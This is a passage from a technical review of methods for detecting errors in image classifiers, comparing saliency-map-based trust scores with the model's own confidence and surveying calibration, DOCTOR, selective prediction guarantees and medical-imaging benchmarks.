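- The reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}\left(h_t, \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(h_t))\right)$. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress maps from normal driving into two numbers and rebuild them, should rebuild an unusual map badly.

To set the alarm level, they recorded scores during normal driving in sunshine and chose a level that about 5% of normal scores should exceed. Each score covers about one second, so this allows about three false alarms per minute in these conditions.

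The test contained 349 failures. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or poor light. The rest happened in sunshine, with versions of the network that had deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. The table compares the three scores with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves. Each monitor used the highest score within a one-second window, and the figures are averages over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure:

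| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 89% | 55% |
| Change between frames | 99% | 44% |
| Reconstruction error | 96% | 44% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% |

In moderately bad weather, SelfOracle predicted 98% of the failures, as many as any of the map scores, but it raised more false alarms. The maps were most clearly better on the faulty networks, where average strength predicted every failure and SelfOracle predicted 74%. The gap came from predictions made further ahead, since SelfOracle predicted 97% of these failures one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead. SelfOracle uses only the camera image, and in one example its score passed the alarm level only once the car had left the road.

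But the faulty networks may also have been an easy test for the maps. The alarm level comes from the intact network, and a faulty network could produce odd maps all the time, whether or not it is about to fail. Stocco and colleagues suggest that these networks are uncertain throughout the drive. Average strength did equally well one second and three seconds before a failure, as one would expect if the monitor detects faulty networks without predicting the particular failure.

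The scores also don't quite match the reasoning behind them. Stocco and colleagues chose average strength because they expected weaker, more scattered maps before a failure, yet the alarm goes off when the average is high. Scattering could explain this. A map with a value of 0.8 on 10% of its pixels averages 0.08, while a map with a value of only 0.3 on 40% of its pixels averages 0.12. The formula for change between frames has a similar problem. If the bright area moves from the left edge of the lane to the right edge, the increases and decreases cancel and the score is zero. (The program may use absolute values, since the distribution that Stocco and colleagues fit to the scores allows only positive ones.)

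ThirdEye's scores could not be compared with the model's confidence, because DAVE-2 returns a single steering angle and no probabilities. A classifier already provides a confidence without extra computation, so scores computed from its maps have to add information that the confidence lacks.

### Comparing a map with the object

For a classifier, a natural check is whether the map covers the object. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation and SafeML*, do this with photographs of skin lesions. They warn against looking only at the map for the predicted class. In one of their examples, that map sits squarely on the lesion even though the label is wrong. Their program therefore computes a Grad-CAM map $L^c$ for every class $c$ and assigns each position to the class with the highest value there:

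$$C(i,j) = \arg\max_c L^c(i,j)$$

The program then compares the highlighted region $R$ with an outline of the lesion, $B$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{spill} = \frac{|R \setminus B|}{|\text{image} \setminus B|}$$

If the map highlights 800 of a lesion's 1,000 pixels and 450 of the 9,000 pixels around it, coverage is 0.8 and spill is 0.05. Correct labels should go with high coverage and low spill. Paxton and colleagues report these correlations with accuracy for two datasets and two networks:

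| Dataset | Network | Coverage | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2017 | MobileNetV2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| ISIC 2017 | Vision Transformer | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| ISIC 2019 | MobileNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| ISIC 2019 | Vision Transformer | −0.12 | 0.03 |

Coverage was informative for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, but useless for the Vision Transformer on ISIC 2019. Higher spill was never associated with lower accuracy, and in one case it was associated with higher accuracy about as strongly as coverage was. This may be because some maps are larger than others, which would raise both coverage and spill. If so, a map's size may matter as much as its position.

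Paxton and colleagues also trained a selector that accepts or rejects each label. On photographs blurred to five different degrees, it accepted 82% to 96% of the correct labels and rejected 66% to 89% of the wrong ones. However, the selector receives the class probabilities as well as the two map scores, and it did best with the Vision Transformer on ISIC 2019, where neither map score correlated with accuracy. In that case, its performance probably came mostly from the probabilities. A selector trained on the probabilities alone would show whether it did, but Paxton and colleagues don't report one.

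In another comparison of the maps with confidence, outputs whose map scores fell within the normal range were right more often than outputs with a probability above 50%. But 50% is a lenient threshold, and raising it would usually increase accuracy too. A fair comparison would keep the same number of outputs under both rules.

This check also requires an outline of the lesion in every new photograph. ISIC 2019 has no outlines, so Paxton and colleagues trained another network to draw them, and errors in those outlines carry over into the trust signal.

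Comparing two maps of the same image avoids the need for an outline. Suppose a factory's inspection network labels a metal part "no defect". A class-agnostic map, which shows where the network's features respond strongly regardless of class, is bright on a scratch. The class-specific map for "no defect" is bright on the smooth metal around it. A simple indicator is the area that both maps highlight, divided by the area that at least one of them highlights:

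$$O = \frac{|R_{\text{specific}} \cap R_{\text{agnostic}}|}{|R_{\text{specific}} \cup R_{\text{agnostic}}|}$$

If each map highlights 30 cells and they share 5, the overlap is 5/55, or 0.09. A low value means that the network responded strongly to something that did not support its label. This could be a missed defect, but it could also be a printed logo or a reflection, so the indicator would flag some parts that were correctly labeled "no defect".

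### Altering the most important features

Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether the label changes. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. The network labels the photograph "banana" when an adversarial sticker is added. When they mask the pixels that contributed most to that label, the label often changes back to "yawl". Masking the most important pixels in the original photograph doesn't change its label.

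The method first computes the attribution $A_j$ of each pixel $x_j$, meaning its contribution to the score $F$ of the predicted class. One way to do this is integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of the pixel as the image changes gradually from a baseline $b$ (such as a black image) to the actual image $x$:

$$A_j(x) = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(b + \alpha(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

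It then creates $S$ altered copies of the image by resetting pixels to the baseline. The probability of resetting pixel $j$ is

$$P(x_j) = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

The attribution-based confidence is the share of copies that keep the original label. If 90 of 100 copies do, it is 0.9.

Dividing the attribution by $x_j$ turns it from a contribution into a sensitivity. For example, if the score is $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 10$ and a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3 and 5, but the ratios are 3 and 0.5, which are the weights. The method therefore resets $x_1$ six times as often as $x_2$. For a real network, the ratio only approximates the sensitivity because the derivation ignores the non-linear part of the attribution.

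Choosing pixels this way requires much less sampling. An image has too many possible alterations to sample evenly, and most random changes wouldn't affect the label because a few pixels usually account for most of the attribution. The method also needs no training images or labelled validation data.

Jha and colleagues tested it on a network for handwritten digits. Of the ordinary digits, 70% scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of the images in notMNIST, a collection of letters. When they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, both the score and the network's accuracy fell. Most attacked images from ImageNet also had low scores. A poster about the same work, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with adversarial patches.

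All of these tests use unfamiliar or deliberately altered images, so they don't show how well the score separates right from wrong labels on ordinary images. It may not separate them well, since a threshold of 0.85 would reject 30% of the digits, even though the digit classifier in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments was 99.2% accurate.

Ordinary mistakes may also persist when part of the evidence is hidden. If an elegant tern has a thick bill and stands in a typical Caspian tern pose, the classifier may still label it a Caspian tern after part of the bill is covered. Hiding one small mark can change a correct label if that mark is the only difference between two species.

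The score also depends on the attributions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the result a conservative estimate on the assumption that the attributions accurately represent each feature's contribution, which "would need to be justified". If the attributions are wrong, the program resets pixels that the network does not use, so the label stays the same and the confidence comes out too high, which would tend to make a bad output look trustworthy.

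### Ranking named concepts

A saliency map shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses named concepts instead of regions. The method works with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which can score how well any phrase matches an image.

They describe each class by K short phrases, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. CLIP scores the image against the phrases of all classes, and the program keeps the K best matches. In a clear photograph of a camel, all K should be camel phrases. A mixture of classes among them warns of an error. Write $a_1, \dots, a_K$ for the best matches in order and $\mathcal{A}_c$ for the phrases of the predicted class $c$. The simple version of the score is the share of matches that belong to the class, and the rank-aware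 version gives higher matches more weight:

$$g_{\text{simple}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k \in \mathcal{A}_c), \qquad g_{\text{ranked}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{1}(a_k \in \mathcal{A}_c)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the phrase belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is proportional to $\log(2 + K - k)$, and the weights sum to 1. With K = 4, the weights are 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14. If two of the four best matches describe a Caspian tern, the simple score is 0.5 wherever they rank. The ranked score is 0.63 if they come first and second, and 0.37 if they come third and fourth.

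In one of their examples, a standard model confidently labels a photograph of a ship near a road "automobile". The best-matching phrases include "road vehicle" and "four wheels" from the automobile list and "cargo area" and "trailer" from the truck list, and this mixture lowers the confidence. The warning depends on the road raising the scores of both classes. If it had raised only the automobile phrases, the confidence would have been high and the label still wrong. Similar species can cause the opposite problem, low confidence in a correct label. "Black cap" describes both terns, so even a correct output could have a mixed list unless the phrases are distinctive.

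The table gives results for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32). "Averaged phrases" is an earlier method that averages each class's phrase scores and uses the largest resulting class probability. "Wrong outputs accepted" is the share of wrong outputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Dataset | AUROC: class names only | AUROC: averaged phrases | AUROC: ranked phrases | Wrong outputs accepted: class names only | Averaged phrases | Ranked phrases |
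|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 73% | 71% | 72% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.776 | 80% | 78% | 71% |
| RESISC45 (satellite) | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.782 | 80% | 82% | 77% |

Ranked phrases improved the AUROC over CLIP's ordinary confidence by about 0.02 at most. They reduced accepted errors more clearly, with the largest drop being nine points on EuroSAT, but on every dataset more than half of the wrong outputs were still accepted.

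The columns also cover different outputs, because the phrases determine the label as well as its score. On EuroSAT, this raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. Averaged phrases are the fairer comparison because their accuracy is closer. On ImageNet, where averaged and ranked phrases were equally accurate, ranking made almost no difference. The simple count did somewhat better there, accepting 69% of the wrong outputs. The concepts seem to help a little, but the evidence for ranking them comes mostly from the smaller datasets.

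### When a concentrated map goes with doubt

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) found that a network's maps were less scattered when it was in trouble, the opposite of what ThirdEye's designers expected. They trained the network on OrganAMNIST, a collection of small abdominal CT images from 11 organ classes. Their system returns a prediction set, a list of possible organs meant to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. The list has one organ when the network is fairly sure and several when it isn't.

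For 1,000 test images, they compared the size of this set with the entropy of the Grad-CAM map, a measure of how widely the map spreads. If $p_i$ is the share of the map's total brightness at pixel $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Images with larger prediction sets had more concentrated maps, with a rank correlation of −0.303. The average entropy was 15.37 for images with one listed organ and 15.16 for images with several. A map spread evenly over about 84% of a 224 by 224 image has an entropy of 15.37, and one spread evenly over about 73% has an entropy of 15.16. The difference is real but modest, and a correlation of this size is of little use for judging any single image.

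Octadion and colleagues conclude that the network was focusing on ambiguous anatomy. This fits some of their examples, in which the network often mislabels other organs as the left kidney and its maps for that class extend into the spleen and the other kidney. But entropy measures only how concentrated a map is, not where it is bright, so entropy alone doesn't support the explanation. If the uncertain images had produced scattered maps, the explanation could just as easily have been that the network had nothing to rely on.

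A program that treats concentrated maps as trustworthy would therefore tend to favour the more doubtful images on this dataset. Deciding whether a concentrated map should raise or lower trust requires labelled images from the same task. Even then, the OrganAMNIST result wouldn't show that the map adds information beyond the classifier's confidence. It relates the maps to the size of the prediction set, not to whether the predicted label was wrong, and the system computes that size from the class probabilities.

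### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map's shape is hard to interpret, partly because the map may not show what the network used. Researchers have developed several tests of whether it does.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This removes what the network learned, so a saliency map that reflects that learning should change. Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, another gradient method, kept showing much the same outlines, which suggests that they largely trace edges in the image. Passing this test isn't enough to show that a map is right, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

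Planted features allow a stricter test. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues changed the training data so that they knew what a network had to rely on. For example, one can give bird photographs random labels, so that the birds no longer predict the label, and then add a watermark that matches each label. A network that labels new images like these accurately must be using the watermark, and a faithful attribution map must highlight it. The researchers found several deficiencies in common attribution methods. However, a planted watermark is simpler than natural evidence, so a method that finds it could still miss the features that distinguish two tern species.

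Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, measure faithfulness on an ordinary task by deleting pixels. Their images are wafer maps, which mark the defective chips on a disc of silicon. The program removes pixels in the order of importance that the saliency map gives them and tracks the probability of the predicted class $c$. The deletion score is the area under this curve:

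$$D = \int_0^1 P\left(c \mid x \text{ without its top share } f\right) df$$

If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability falls quickly and the score is low.

The result depended on which network was paired with which method. A small Vision Transformer scored 0.211 with attention rollout, a method that combines the network's own attention weights across layers. Three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM. One of those three, Swin-Tiny, is also a transformer, so the difference isn't simply that transformers are easier to explain. Unlike the Vision Transformer, Swin-Tiny keeps its features in a spatial grid, as convolutional networks do. Jia and colleagues argue that this structure matters more than the type of network.

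When they used RISE, the random-mask method, on all four networks, the scores fell to about 0.1 and most of the gap disappeared. RISE therefore gave better maps for every network, but each map required 4,000 masked copies of the image. The ranking of the networks also depended on how pixels were altered, and it reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero.

Their most troubling finding for trust signals is that the Grad-CAM maps of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 with added attention modules and DenseNet121, hardly depended on the image, even though both networks had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of about 0.90. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same bright patch in the upper left for all nine classes, and most of DenseNet121's had one in a lower corner. The correlation between the map and the position of the defects was 0.04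 for the ResNet and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for the less accurate Vision Transformer. If a map is almost the same for every input, any score of its shape will be almost the same too, so the score will rank outputs poorly.

The small size of the images, 64 by 64 pixels, probably made this worse. At that size, Swin-Tiny's final grid has only 2 by 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map can do little more than highlight a quadrant. Larger photographs produce finer grids. Jia and colleagues also ran a smaller study on photographs of manufactured objects and concluded that the results of such an audit depend on the dataset and the task. Their findings are a reason to test the maps for each new system, but they don't prove that Grad-CAM fails everywhere.

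### Predicting errors without faithful maps

A defender of these scores could reply that a trust signal only has to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones, and doesn't have to be faithful. If odd maps regularly precede driving failures, ThirdEye can raise useful alarms even if the maps are wrong about which pixels influence the steering. This could happen because the calculation behind a map uses the network's features and gradients, which may be unusual on difficult images even when the map highlights the wrong pixels.

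This reply is correct, but accepting it removes much of the reason for using explanations. If a faithful map shows that a network used the beach to identify a tern, a biologist can predict that the classifier will be unreliable inland, without collecting any inland photographs. A score that only correlates with errors doesn't support this kind of prediction. It can only be justified with labelled images, and the correlation may disappear when the network or the camera changes. On ISIC 2019, for example, Paxton and colleagues' coverage score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.69 for one network and −0.12 for the other.

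The system also couldn't honestly present the map to a user as the reason for rejecting a label. The score would be just another number computed from an image and a network, to be judged by whether it detects errors that confidence misses.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

Several related methods use explanations to detect inputs unlike the training data. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks the gradients behind an attribution for abnormal patterns, such as an unusual number of zeros. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2023) trains an extra network to draw a heatmap that stays near zero for familiar images and is bright where an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that a method can also detect wrong predictions, although test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make it seem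 that it can.

Suppose a digit classifier labels 900 digits correctly and 100 incorrectly, and also receives 1,000 pictures of clothing, which it necessarily mislabels. Every digit gets a score of 0.9 and every clothing picture gets 0.1. Over all 2,000 outputs, the score's failure-detection AUROC is 0.95, because each correct output scores higher than every clothing picture and ties with every mislabelled digit. On the digits alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because the score doesn't distinguish correctly labelled digits from mislabelled ones.

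A system may therefore need separate checks for unfamiliar inputs and for wrong labels. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that a system that uses attribution-based confidence to monitor its predictions would probably need a second guard to monitor the environment.

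## Relying on the model's own confidence

The checks described so far all add a second network, a store of training images or a saliency map to the base classifier. The simplest policy uses only the classifier's own probability for the label, accepting the output when that probability is high and rejecting it otherwise.

The best argument for relying on the model's own confidence is that the class score already sums up the evidence. In the network design that Zhou and colleagues studied, the score is the average of the class activation map over the grid. The map also shows where the evidence is, but a program that reduced the map to its average would just recover the score.

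Another argument comes from statistics. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, work out the best possible rule for rejecting outputs. Write $\mathrm{Pe}(x)$ for the probability that the label of input $x$ is wrong. The ideal rule rejects inputs that are much more common among wrong outputs than among right ones, and Bayes' rule turns that comparison into

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{wrong})}{p(x \mid \text{right})} = \frac{\mathrm{Pe}(x)}{1-\mathrm{Pe}(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

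The last fraction is the same for every input, so the ideal rule rejects the inputs with the highest $\mathrm{Pe}(x)$. If the classifier's probabilities were exact, $\mathrm{Pe}(x)$ would be one minus the largest class probability, and nothing else computed from the image could improve the ranking. Training pushes the probabilities towards their exact values because it penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. Real networks still fall short of this ideal, and the size of the gap can only be measured by experiment.

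### The maximum-probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the largest class probability the standard baseline for failure detection. They trained ordinary networks on images and text, and measured how well this one number separated right from wrong outputs:

| Task | Error rate | Failure-detection AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
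|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 69% |

The digit classifier's average confidence was 86% when it was wrong and 91% when the input was random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. But correct outputs usually had even higher probabilities, so ranking outputs by confidence still worked well.

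A good ranking can still send many correct outputs to a person. On CIFAR-10, where one output in twenty was wrong, the average precision at detecting errors was 0.43, far better than the 0.05 expected by chance. Even so, a little over half of the rejected outputs were correct, averaged over the possible thresholds.

### Calibration and ranking

A common objection to using confidence is that neural networks are overconfident. This is a complaint about calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ outputs into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

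$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Failure detection depends on how a classifier ranks its outputs by confidence, and a badly calibrated classifier can still rank them well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* illustrates this with two simulated models that always predict the same labels. The first reports the true probability $p$ that its label is correct, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second reports $0.9 + 0.1p$, so its confidence averages 0.95 even though half its labels are wrong. The ECE is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both have an AUROC of 0.82 because $0.9 + 0.1p$ ranks the outputs in the same order as $p$.

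Temperature scaling, a standard cure for overconfidence, divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before softmax. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* treats it as having no effect on failure detection. With two classes this is exactly right, but with three or more the order can change:

| Class scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
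| 4, 3, −10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Scaling therefore changes which output is trusted more, from the first to the second. In practice the effect seems small. When Granese and colleagues divided the scores by 1.3, the AUROC of the largest probability rose from 0.938 to 0.942 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.869 to 0.871 on CIFAR-100, and it didn't change on two other image datasets.

So overconfidence alone is no reason to stop using confidence to decide which outputs to trust. But it is a problem when a user chooses a threshold by assuming the probabilities are accurate. For example, a rule that accepts every output with confidence above 0.9 would accept all of the second simulated model's outputs.

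Better calibration also can't restore accuracy that a classifier has lost. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a classifier for digestive tract images that found only 41.7% of the diseased cases under distribution shift. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.172 to 0.036 but did not change how well it separated the two classes. Abstaining helped more, raising balanced accuracy from 64.6% to 79.8% when the system kept only the most confident quarter of its outputs, but this meant sending three quarters of the images to a doctor.

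### DOCTOR and the rest of the probabilities

The largest probability ignores how the classifier divides the remainder among the other classes. Granese and colleagues' method, DOCTOR, uses the whole list. It computes

$$g(x) = \sum_c P_c^2$$

and rejects the label if $(1-g)/g$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. If one drew two labels at random according to the classifier's probabilities, $g$ would be the chance that they agree. Here are two hypothetical photographs:

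| | Caspian tern | Elegant tern | Herring gull | g | (1 − g)/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.19 |

With $\gamma = 1$, DOCTOR accepts "Caspian tern" for the first photograph and rejects it for the second, even though the largest probability is higher for the second.

If the probabilities were exact, DOCTOR would rank the two labels in the wrong order, since the second would be right 62% of the time and the first only 60%. Using the other classes' probabilities helps only if the classifier's probabilities are inexact in a particular way, for instance if it overstates its first choice more when the remaining probability is spread over several classes.

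In the tests by Granese and colleagues, using the whole list of probabilities instead of only the largest made almost no difference on images. The AUROC was 0.940 against 0.938 for the largest probability on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 against 0.869 on CIFAR-100, and the two signals tied on the other two datasets. The reported gain was larger for film reviews (0.844 against 0.837), but these have only two classes, positive and negative, and with two classes $g$ rises whenever the largest probability does. Both signals therefore put the reviews in the same order, so the gap can't reflect a better ranking.

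A second version of DOCTOR has the same problem on CIFAR-10. It rejects a label if $(1-P_{\max})/P_{\max}$ is too high, which is equivalent to setting a threshold on the largest probability, yet its reported AUROC is 0.685. The most likely cause is the set of thresholds Granese and colleagues used to compute the ROC curves.

Granese and colleagues got a clearer improvement by also changing every pixel very slightly, in a direction that depends on the gradient of DOCTOR's ratio. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.940 to 0.952. With a threshold that catches 95% of the errors, the share of correct outputs rejected fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. This version needs access to gradients and a second run of the network. They also had no separate validation images and reported the settings that worked well on average, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

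### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

To act on a trust signal, a user needs a threshold. The method by Geifman and El-Yaniv finds one that keeps the error rate below a chosen target. It sorts $m$ labelled images by the signal, picks a cut-off, and counts the errors $k$ among the $n$ images above it. The observed error rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the program computes an upper bound $b$ on the true rate by solving

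$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample would have $k$ or fewer errors with a probability of only $\delta'$. When $b$ is below the target, the program tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. This binary search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. The bound could be wrong by chance at each step, so the program divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by the number of steps to get $\delta'$.

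With 5,000 labelled images, there are 13 steps. For $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 1%, the equation then requires at least 943 accepted images with no errors, or more if there are a few errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. For a target error rate of 5%, the system answered 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 45% on CIFAR-100 and 49% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They also tried measuring confidence with MC-dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. It did about as well as the largest probability on the two CIFAR datasets but much worse on ImageNet, where its error rate was over 20% with 60% of the photographs answered, compared with 10% for the largest probability.

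The guarantee holds for any trust signal, so it isn't a reason to prefer the model's own confidence. With a signal that ranks outputs badly, the guarantee still holds, but the system must abstain more often.

### How rivals compare in benchmarks

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* compared nine trust signals in 2022 on six kinds of medical image, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. None of the more advanced signals consistently beat the largest class probability. The advanced signals included DOCTOR, the Trust Score, MC-dropout, ensembles of several networks, and ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability the base classifier gives to the true class. All the advanced signals except DOCTOR also require extra training, extra fitting or slower prediction.

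"Consistently" allows for exceptions, since a competing signal may do better on one dataset and worse on the next. A hospital with enough labelled images of its own could test which signal works best on them. The comparison also didn't include any signal based on saliency maps.

That benchmark mostly used test images from the same source as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues objected that tests of trust signals cover only a fraction of realistic distribution shifts. Their own comparison covered a wider range, and the largest class probability did best overall. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports much the same for four biomedical tasks under distribution shift. No method beat the largest probability across the tasks, but in three of the four, a substantial number of errors still went undetected.

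Signals from inside a network may often fail to do better partly because they also respond to changes that don't affect the outputs. The more recent *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* monitored two chest X-ray classifiers under 30 kinds of image change. In six further tests, it altered the networks' internal features without changing the outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, while the class-score monitor never did. The average change in the classifier's probabilities was the best predictor of how much worse those probabilities would get, and neither of the two feature signals beat a constant guess. However, a feature signal did best on some other measures of damage, and all of these monitors assess whole sets of images rather than single outputs.

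### Errors that come with high confidence

Confidence depends on each class's total score, not on where that score came from. In the earlier example with three photographs, A got its score for "Caspian tern" from the thick bill, and B got the same score from the beach. If the other scores are equal too, the two labels have the same confidence. If B turns out to show an elegant tern, its label is wrong, but no confidence threshold could reject it and keep A's.

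The main weakness of relying on the model's confidence is that a shortcut, such as a beach in the background, raises the confidence whether or not the predicted label is right. Labelled test images from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut still works on them.

The size of the problem varies greatly between models, even on the same task. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares networks that outline tumours on scans by classifying each point. On scans where they failed completely, two networks had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to be an obvious warning, while the third, a transformer, averaged about 0.98.

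A classifier can also become highly confident in every output. *The dashboard says “perfect”* describes a network attack detector that, on traffic from a later year, labelled every connection harmless with confidence above 0.99. A monitoring program that estimates accuracy from the share of outputs above a confidence threshold reported 100% accuracy.

At the other extreme, *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* reports that a classifier of bone lesions on X-rays made no errors when its confidence was above 0.78. Sending every output with confidence below 0.80 to a doctor would have caught all the missed cancers the analysis found. But the analysis covered only the best-performing part of each of three training runs, and the researchers proposed the 0.80 threshold after seeing the errors.

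### What another signal has to add

A rival signal has to add information to confidence, and comparing their AUROCs doesn't show whether it does. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, and that a saliency score is high for half of the 1,000. If 450 outputs in each half are correct, the score adds nothing at this level of confidence. It could still have a good AUROC over all outputs because it tends to be high when confidence is high. If instead 490 of the high-scoring outputs and 410 of the low-scoring ones were correct, the score would be useful even if its AUROC were lower than that of confidence.

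The right test of an evidence-based signal is whether combining it with confidence ranks outputs better than confidence alone. The test must use new outputs, because a combination fitted to labelled examples can look better on those examples by chance.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran this test with a simple distance in feature space. He trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 1,000 others to find the centre of each class. The distance signal is how far an image lies from the centre of its predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted on another 1,000 images, combined the signals. These are the results on 10,000 test images, where entropy measures how widely the class probabilities are spread:

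| Trust signal | Failure-detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| Largest probability and entropy | 0.9235 |
| Largest probability, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |
| Distance alone | 0.8224 |

Adding the distance made the ranking clearly worse. It also reduced how often the system could answer under a guarantee similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. For a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images, the system answered 84.8% of the time with entropy and 80.6% with all three signals. With 250 labelled images, the three-signal combination couldn't meet the target at any threshold. Under Gogulapati's settings, meeting it would have required at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or more images if a few were wrong, so a few errors near the top of the ranking are enough to rule out a guarantee.

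This combination failed, but a better one might work. Giving the distance a weight of zero would have preserved the AUROC of about 0.923. The regression didn't do so, perhaps because it had only 76 errors to learn from and because, as Gogulapati notes, logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the labels rather than the quality of the ranking. The experiment also used a crude distance, one dataset and one training run, with no distribution shift, which limits how far the result generalises. Xiong and colleagues' NeighborAgg did beat its probabilities-only version, though on tabular data rather than images.

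Scores based on saliency maps have to pass the same test, and they have the most room to improve on the model's own confidence under distribution shift. Chapagai and colleagues examine that case using chest X-rays from new hospitals.

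## Whether explanations reveal errors that confidence misses

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and scored the saliency maps for their decisions. They then tested whether this score revealed errors that the networks' confidence missed, at the same hospital and at others whose images were not used in training.

### The test at three sites

The networks were DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both were trained on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US research hospital. The test images were 21,834 X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, each network made a separate yes-or-no decision on up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or fluid around the lungs (effusion), for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

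A network flags a finding if its probability $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which Chapagai and colleagues set for each finding using NIH images. Their main measure of confidence is the margin between the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

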